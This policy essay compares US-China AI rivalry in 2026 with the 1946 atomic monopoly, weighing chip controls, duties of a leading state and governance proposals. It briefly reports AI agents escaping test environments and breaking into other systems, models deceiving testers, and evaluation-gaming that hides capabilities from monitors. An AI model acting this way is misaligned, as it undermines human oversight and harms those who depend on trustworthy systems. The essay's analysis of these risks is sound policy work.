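In June 2026 Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 per cent, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had been 9 per cent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to prefer a small gap, but Bloomberg's figures had also been falling.

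Such percentages can make models look closer than they are. If the best American model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and the best Chinese model answers 94, the Chinese model scores about 3 per cent lower but makes twice as many mistakes. Public rankings also leave out the stronger models that leading American companies have not released.

Time is a better measure for a comparison with 1946. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Even nine months would be short compared with the atomic monopoly's four years.

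American officials in 1946 had only one serious rival programme to worry about. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American AI companies against a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement that bound today's best-known Chinese company might not cover the one that is best known next year.

Many Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the best of these models are Chinese. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), their developers justify the practice partly by saying that security teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defence. Attackers can adapt them too, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Still, countries with no leading AI company can use systems nearly as good as the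 best American ones without Washington's permission, which no country could do with bombs or reactors in 1946.

### Chips as the new uranium

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the true shares may differ.

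The American share depends on foreign suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, but TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. If the Netherlands or Taiwan refused to supply these goods, AI development would slow in the United States as well as in China. This dependence gives foreign governments some bargaining power, as Britain's share of the Congo's uranium gave Britain in 1947, but no say in how American companies use the chips they already have.

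Advanced chips are the closest parallel to uranium because a leading AI developer needs many of them and few places can make them. American export controls have the same basic aim as the Combined Development Trust's purchases of ore. They probably also have the same limit, since a determined rival can develop a worse source at home. China is already building its own chip industry.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways and harder in others. They become outdated within a few years, so a country that cannot buy new ones falls behind even if it has a large stock. But a company can rent chips in another country over the internet, whereas nobody in Moscow could use the plants at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium. A thief can also copy a trained model without taking any chips.

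The American government tried to close the rental route in November 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
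- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published figures, about 760 of its H200 chips would reach that threshold.
- Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips among several buildings.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying users that have American headquarters.

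The threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that companies use to train the largest models. Enforcement is harder because the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a data centre can change customers after the chips arrive. The rule covers such changes, but it can be enforced only if someone detects them.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That system would also have controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The United States now has detailed rules for the chips but has dropped a control on model weights.

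The United States lets China buy some AI chips under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best of these was still the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, Chinese leaders are accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on the United States later, much as Bevin did when he argued for a British bomb.

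### Where the atomic comparison fails

Some American officials have compared AI to the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) collects these examples and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The table compares the two technologies on the points that matter most for international control.

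| Question | Atomic energy in 1946 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | A government project | Mainly private companies |
| Who uses it? | The military and a few laboratories | Businesses, governments and the public worldwide |
| What would reveal a violation? | An unauthorised mine or plant, under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Possibly a large undeclared data centre, but most forbidden work could look like permitted work |
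| Does its strategic value level off? | Largely, once a state can retaliate after any attack | No clear limit so far |
| How clear is the danger? | Two destroyed cities | Tests, incidents and forecasts |
| Could a lead grow by itself? | No, since bombs do not design better bombs | Possibly, since AI does some AI research |

Zaidi and Dafoe drew most of these contrasts in 2021, and several still hold. They noted that private companies would keep advancing AI regardless of what governments did. The American government owned its bombs and plants in 1946, so it could have offered them to an international body once Congress agreed. Today it would first need the legal power to make AI companies comply.

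Gibbons compares the heads of those companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions, although an executive who releases a model does not attack anyone, and any harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She finds the nuclear analogy useful where it draws attention to this concentration of power. Her argument also means that a state can't meet its duties to outsiders simply by restraining its own armed forces, because a company may make the most important decisions.

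Zaidi and Dafoe expected violations to be harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide, but an observer cannot tell from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Lilienthal's board responded to a similar problem with reactors by proposing international ownership. The equivalent for AI would be to put the world's large data centres under one body, which would disrupt far more of the economy than taking over a handful of atomic plants would have in 1946.

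They also noted that nuclear weapons add less and less security once a state can be sure of striking back, and saw no such plateau for AI. A country behind in AI may therefore fear that it will never have enough to be secure. The comparison with 1946 needs an important qualification, because China already has nuclear weapons. An American lead in AI does not by itself let the United States threaten China's survival without risking its own, unless AI makes it possible to defeat China's nuclear forces.

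Other items on the 2021 list have become dated. Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as more public than atomic technology and cheaper to enter. That is still true for people who use open-weight models, but the leading companies now keep their best methods secret and spend sums on training that few others can afford. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the great powers' interests were more directly opposed in 1946 than in 2021, but five more years of chip restrictions and military competition have narrowed that difference.

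The danger is easier to recognise than it was in 2021, when the risk of AI accidents could seem subtle or fantastic. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes recent cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments and broke into other systems. These incidents give governments something concrete to discuss, but they are much weaker evidence of catastrophe than Hiroshima was, and a leader who doubts the larger danger can dismiss them.

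### Whether a lead could grow by itself

AI can help to build better AI, whereas an atomic stockpile did not help its owner to invent the next weapon. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, tracks scores on PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI system tries to improve an open-weight model. The best score was 9.9 per cent in September 2025, 23.2 per cent in March 2026 and 44.7 per cent in August. The August result came from a specialised research system built around Claude Opus 5. Without that system, Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 per cent. The test covers only one part of AI research, so it can't show that AI could run the whole process, but the improvement in under a year is large.

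A six-month lead can matter more when progress is faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is always six months behind and that AI capability doubles every year. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If research speeds up until capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader's systems four times as capable.

The delay itself would grow only if the leader could improve its systems in ways the rival could not match. More chips could make this possible by letting a country run more AI researchers and experiments. But rivals can shorten the delay by learning from published work, hiring experienced staff, or distilling or stealing the leader's models. Chinese companies are also pursuing self-improvement. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training",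 and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the idea of AI improving itself "a very plain idea".

This uncertainty weakens Stimson's argument for an early agreement, which was that the lead would end anyway. An American official who expects the AI lead to grow has less reason to accept that argument. A Chinese official who expects the same has more reason to want limits soon, and to refuse any plan that lets American companies continue their research while China opens its data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes the concentration of power among the main challenges of such rapid progress. Other countries have reason to worry about it whether the United States or China is ahead.

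### What a leader owes when it is not alone

Most arguments that the sole holder of a technology has duties to others depend on how much power it has over them, so these arguments also apply to a state with a large lead, though some apply more weakly.

| Duty | How it changes when the state leads but is not alone |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The leader still owes warnings about dangers that it sees first; close rivals owe the same |
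| No coercion | Unchanged |
| A reasonable offer | The leader and its close rivals share it |
| Outside checks | Still owed in proportion to the leader's power, but a check on one state protects others only from that state |
| Shared benefits | Weaker where other countries can get a good substitute elsewhere |
| Promises to partners | Unchanged |

The main difference is what a state can achieve by acting alone. If the United States had stopped making bombs in 1946, no country would have made them for a while, but if it stopped developing AI today, Chinese companies could take the lead within months. A duty to stop alone, or to place the technology under international control before others do, therefore depends largely on having a monopoly, while a duty to propose limits that both leaders would observe does not.

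The leading country's duty to disclose dangers comes more from what it knows than from the power it holds. The company with the most advanced model may be the first to see a model deceive its testers or break into a computer system. Other governments need to be warned because their own companies may build models that can do the same a few months later. The leader can describe the danger without explaining how to build the model.

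Export controls raise the question of coercion. Refusing to sell advanced chips to a rival is not a threat, and a state has no general duty to equip a competitor's armed forces. Washington would be acting coercively if it tried to win an unrelated dispute by threatening to cut off a country that already depended on American AI. The new licences for Brazil and the four Asian countries fall between these cases. Their stated purpose is to stop diversion to China, but they also give the United States more power over countries that are not the target. The exclusion for users with American headquarters makes that power harder to justify to the others.

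### What the United States offers

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House treated AI as a race that the United States had to win. It proposed to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, enforce export controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan would share the benefits of AI with allies on commercial terms, but it includes no outside check on American AI.

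President Trump has mostly defended the same position. On 13 September 2026 he accepted the need for some regulation but said that winning would help address AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Nine days later, in a speech to the UN, he promised to encourage the technology and said that American documents would call it "super intelligence", according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). He uses the term for AI in general, and it does not mean that anyone has built AI far beyond human ability.

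Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and to a communication channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, so each government can decide for itself whether it has anything to disclose.

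The next day Trump ruled out closer cooperation. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is a fair argument against giving China American models or methods, but a poor one against discussing accidents or mutual limits, which would not require the United States to give up its lead. In early October he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

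Trump's position softened slightly after he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The following day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Chinese record of the Shenzhen meeting adds little, so the evidence for the new commitment comes mainly from American accounts, and neither side has described a way to check it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

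At home, the government still relies mostly on voluntary measures. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described an executive order that created a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the same newsletter, examined three major proposals for binding oversight that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

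These bills would regulate American companies and offer nothing to foreign governments. They matter internationally because the president can't reliably promise Beijing that American companies will observe a limit he has no legal power to enforce. Roosevelt's promises to Britain failed partly because Congress had never seen them. A domestic law passed before an agreement would make an American promise on AI more credible.

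### What China and the United Nations offer

China speaks much more favourably of international governance. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan calling for shared standards, cooperation on safety, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi promoted cooperation again before the summit.

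On paper, the Chinese proposals do better than the American ones on sharing benefits with poorer countries, but they are vaguer about what China itself would give up. The action plan does not propose letting foreign inspectors visit Chinese data centres or letting an international body stop a Chinese company's training run. A government that is behind also has an interest in rules that would restrain the leader, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. That is a reason to ask for details, and the United States could test the offer by proposing an equal exchange of safety information.

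Some evidence suggests that Chinese concern about AI is more than diplomacy. The government's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce systems with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

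As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. It is still useful evidence because its main readers are Party members, and the leadership has less reason to impress them with talk of cooperation than it has to impress foreign diplomats. If Chinese leaders do fear losing control of AI, they have a reason to accept limits. Stalin lacked that reason because he seems to have had little fear of the bomb.

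The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of forty experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments, companies and others discuss policy. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help smaller countries judge what the leading states tell them, which would partly meet the duty of disclosure. But it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results, so it depends on what developers choose to publish.

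The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in early 2026, and its officials have rejected any central international control of AI. China supports a leading role for the UN. The UNAEC, too, could only make recommendations, but the General Assembly had asked it to design a system of control. The Assembly has given neither of the new AI bodies a comparable task.

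## Proposals for what a leading AI state should offer

American and Chinese leaders have agreed to keep talking about AI, but they have not settled on any specific limits. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have proposed bargains in much more detail. Most of these deal with superintelligence in the strict sense of AI far beyond human ability. The disputes of 1946 suggest five questions to ask about each proposal:

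1. What does the leader give up, and when?
2. What must the rival reveal, and when?
3. Who judges whether someone has broken the agreement?
4. Who is ahead if the system collapses?
5. Who gets the benefits?

### A halt to training more powerful models

The strictest of the detailed proposals comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; published by a conference in July 2026) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems, which concern how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Everyone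 could keep using existing models.

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model, and sets two thresholds:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers may do as they like.

The upper limit is low enough that the agreement would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

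Enforcement relies on large training runs needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. No one would be allowed to keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This limit brings back the "red light" of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, because a larger undeclared cluster would break the agreement whatever its owner was doing with it. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would still have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, and at first they would need continuing physical access to the chips.

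Limits on chips would not be enough, since researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer cover it. They would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a good idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a government that wanted to cheat could secretly employ a few of these people.

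The same rules would bind both countries, which makes the terms fairer than Baruch's. The United States would still lose more from a halt, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would cede its technological lead. They list other drawbacks: the world would forgo the benefits of better AI, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their monitoring powers. On the risk of abuse, they argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which many experts consider about right, justifies the agreement. Someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller could reasonably reject it.

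An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The two governments would also verify each other's compliance independently. With only two members at first, the council would have nobody to break a tie when one accused the other, so each would in practice judge for itself. The governments could respond to a violation with diplomacy, then sanctions, and finally other means of disrupting the forbidden work.

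If the agreement collapsed, the side with the most chips could resume training first. That is now the United States, though Chinese factories could change this if the halt lasted decades. Scher and colleagues admit that a government might build superintelligence soon after breaking out, leaving others little time to react. Destroying the chips and chip factories might give the world a decade or more of warning, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

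Scher and colleagues accept that neither government would sign the full agreement now, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding the burdensome restrictions as political support grows. But they wanted the restrictions in place before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. AI systems already do part of that work, so delay makes it more likely that governments will need both kinds of control.

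### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario about how the United States and China might cooperate. *AI 2040* presents the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

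In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan begins with each country publicly declaring its compute. The whole world then stops training new models, probably with inspectors checking that chips are only running existing ones, while governments negotiate at length. They end up with a joint system for regulating AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls the linchpin of the plan.

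After the pause, AI improves again, but slowly. Most of the improvement comes from adding chips, and the governments deliberately hold back better training methods. This helps verification, since inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Researchers must also publish their methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the basic bargain as arms control, in which each country can move slowly because it no longer has to worry that the other is cutting corners.

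Plan A is meant to be temporary. Its supporters expect any pause meant to be permanent to collapse within years or decades, perhaps in a worse political climate, and they think a longer pause increases the risk that someone builds superintelligence in secret. The plan therefore uses the time for alignment research. But in a reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project said that a much longer halt was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

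Readers of the announcement argued about openness. One wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods, because a sufficiently efficient method could let people build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. Publishing the method would remove that advantage but make the method available to everyone else. Holding back research, if it works, reduces both dangers, which is why Plan A resembles the Scher draft more than its statements about openness suggest.

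The plan's main difficulty is political. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington is likely to refuse for that reason. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman is right that inspection cannot settle who should be ahead. But giving China this access and time is a smaller concession than it sounds if the American lead is only months and will not grow.

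The governments would also have to settle accusations of cheating. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic describes a system in which each side can destroy the other's most valuable computing equipment if it thinks the other is doing something unsafe. The critic complains that the plan has no procedure for resolving disputes before either side resorts to this, and compares it to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The threat might deter open violations, but it would be too drastic to be believable in an ambiguous case, such as a training run that only one side calls safe. An atomic threat over Romania in 1945 was hard to believe for much the same reason.

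Plan A aims to spread the benefits and power of AI widely. The summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes very fast economic growth during the slowdown, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people would then depend on how governments distributed the income, so a promise to share it would matter far more than it did in 1946.

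### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

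They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word or fragment of a word in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N be the probabilities it gave to the N fragments that actually followed. Then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

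A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 1/8, the loss falls to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum that no company's model could go below until the company had met the safety condition.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed industry-wide limits a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He also published OpenAI's figures. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the proposal but pointed out that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts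 of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach a model to solve problems, write code and behave well.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures and his three objections:

- **The measure misses real progress.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
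- **Companies could cheat cheaply.** A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as capable.
- **Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks that stage carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but outside evidence supports the first objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity. Their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies too, two years under a perplexity limit would bring roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov doubts that the rate would transfer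 exactly, since companies under a limit would look harder for other ways to improve.

Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger, but they are harder to measure in a way that two suspicious governments would accept, because a company could train a model to do badly on the tests. Limits on compute can also miss advanced models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, so a threshold at that level would not cover them. The much lower limit in the Scher draft would probably catch most of them, but it would also ban many less advanced models.

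A common limit would let a rival catch up. If the leader reached the limit nine months before its rival and then waited a year for better safeguards, the two would be level for the last three months. OpenAI's leaders say shared rules are needed to keep careful companies from falling behind, but they did not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or suggest a penalty. A government would have to supply all three before it could offer the plan to another country. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States taking the lead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Pachocki favour an international body that could slow development.

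### Building AI together

A leader could instead invite other countries to share ownership of the technology. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) recommend studying Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. They think it is a better guide than the Manhattan Project because satellites, like AI, were mainly commercial but had strategic importance.

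The United States led the world in communications satellites when it helped to found Intelsat in 1964. Its representative, the company Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the votes. For major decisions, Comsat needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent, so the others could block it only by withholding more than two-thirds of their combined votes. The founders agreed to renegotiate these terms, and permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent. By then the organisation was working and had attracted dozens of countries.

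This is an encouraging example of a leader gradually accepting outside checks. The United States had its own reasons to accept them, since an international telephone call needs a ground station at each end and other governments controlled theirs. The countries that supply the United States with chips could likewise bargain for a real share of control over AI, but most others have much less to bargain with. A published treaty with fixed voting shares would at least be more durable than the private notes Britain relied on in 1943 and 1944.

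Intelsat did little about the rivalry with Moscow. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint AI project limited to the United States and its allies would probably leave China in the same position, and it might intensify the race by combining the allies' money and talent. Admitting China would make the project much more like Plan A.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign that began in 2024, takes the 1946 proposal as its precedent and calls for an international authority over the most dangerous AI and a joint public laboratory. States would write the treaty in an assembly modelled on the convention that drafted the American constitution, with weighted votes so that no single country could veto the text.

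Weighted voting would avoid one cause of deadlock, but a country that disliked the result could still refuse to join. The UNAEC had no veto either, and its vote of ten to none bound nobody. The assembly could be useful if many smaller states agreed on terms and then asked both leaders to accept them. Those terms would need to set a date for the leader's main concession, which Baruch mistakenly left undated.

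### Sharing models, computing power and income

Benefit sharing requires less of the leader, because the leader keeps control of the technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing access to AI systems, sharing the resources needed to develop them, and sharing the money the systems earn. It gives several reasons for sharing, including economic development, poorer countries' control over their own technology, and support for agreements on AI safety.

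**Access to models** is the quickest to provide. A company can let foreign users send questions to a model in an American data centre, perhaps free or at a low price. The users get medical advice, teaching or software but not the model, so a rival learns relatively little unless it uses distillation, which means training its own model on the answers. But the company or its government can end access at any time, which creates the dependence that Bevin feared in 1947. Releasing the model's weights removes that dependence but also gives the weights to the rival.

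**Computing power** lets a country adapt models to its own languages and needs. The leader could ship chips or rent out time on chips kept at home. Shipped chips give the recipient more independence, but someone could divert them or use them for forbidden training. India's use of the CIRUS reactor shows why the two sides should agree on inspection before delivery. Rented time is safer for the leader and easier to withdraw.

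Sharing **income** transfers the least capability. Suppose AI companies earn $2 trillion a year in profits and promise other countries a fifth of everything above $1.2 trillion (these numbers are invented). That would provide $160 billion a year, or about $20 for each of eight billion people. If it went only to the poorest billion, they would get $160 each. Other countries may find the promise hard to trust, because a future Congress or company board could stop the payments just when they became large. A fund that received shares in the companies now and was run by independent trustees would be harder to cancel.

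None of the three would reassure China about American power, and China can already build good models of its own. They would do more for countries without a leading AI company. A government could reasonably require safeguards in return for chips or advanced models, as with reactors, but it would have less justification for attaching political conditions to a medical model.

### Keeping the lead

Many people think a leader should offer its rival very little. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a clear lead so that it can slow down for safety at the critical moment. He wrote that once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up the race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies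 gain a decisive advantage and then share AI with a growing group of countries that supported the coalition. He compared this to Atoms for Peace.

The case for keeping an American lead deserves serious consideration. China's government already watches and censors its people and could use advanced AI to do so far more thoroughly, and no one has yet shown that an inspection system could stop it from cheating. If the United States halted and China secretly continued, the world could end up dominated by the worse of the two powers. Groves made a similar argument in 1945, but an American lead could be more useful now because AI might help defend against dangerous AI, whereas atomic bombs could not make other bombs safe.

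Amodei now combines this strategy with a slowdown. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that industry and democratic governments control the pace of development. He also proposes seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for American legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

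A lead gives a country limited time to be careful. If the leader is nine months ahead and works at half speed while the rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after eighteen months. Export controls might extend this time by slowing the rival. The leader still has to use the time well, and the people judging whether it has may be the ones who profit from moving faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this complaint about Amodei, whose own company was ahead, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's proposed law is a partial answer, but it would give no one outside the United States a say.

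Aschenbrenner's offer asks China to rely on promises from a country that has already won and no longer needs anything from it. Nobody could then make the United States keep its word, which is an extreme commitment problem. A Chinese government that saw this coming would have strong reasons to speed up its own AI development, steal models or attack before the American lead became decisive. The strategy might still be better than a bad agreement, but the offer would be far more convincing if the United States made it while China could still refuse.

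### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that any country could keep such a lead in peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country would see a rival's attempt to gain total dominance through AI as a threat to its survival and would sabotage it. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. It would work as follows:

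1. A state discovers through spying that a rival is close to a decisive advance.
2. It warns the rival, or secretly interferes with the project by damaging software or equipment.
3. If the project goes on, the state moves to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.
4. The rival, expecting this, does not make the attempt.

The proposals are meant to make the stand-off safer by clarifying how far each side would go, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. Alongside deterrence, they call for keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and for competing in areas such as drones and chip manufacture.

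This approach is very attractive because neither side has to trust the other or sign anything. It also takes into account that China has some power to stop an American bid for dominance, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1946. But it works only if each side can see a decisive advance coming. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that governments could easily miss one or imagine one that isn't there, because better algorithms leave few visible signs. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

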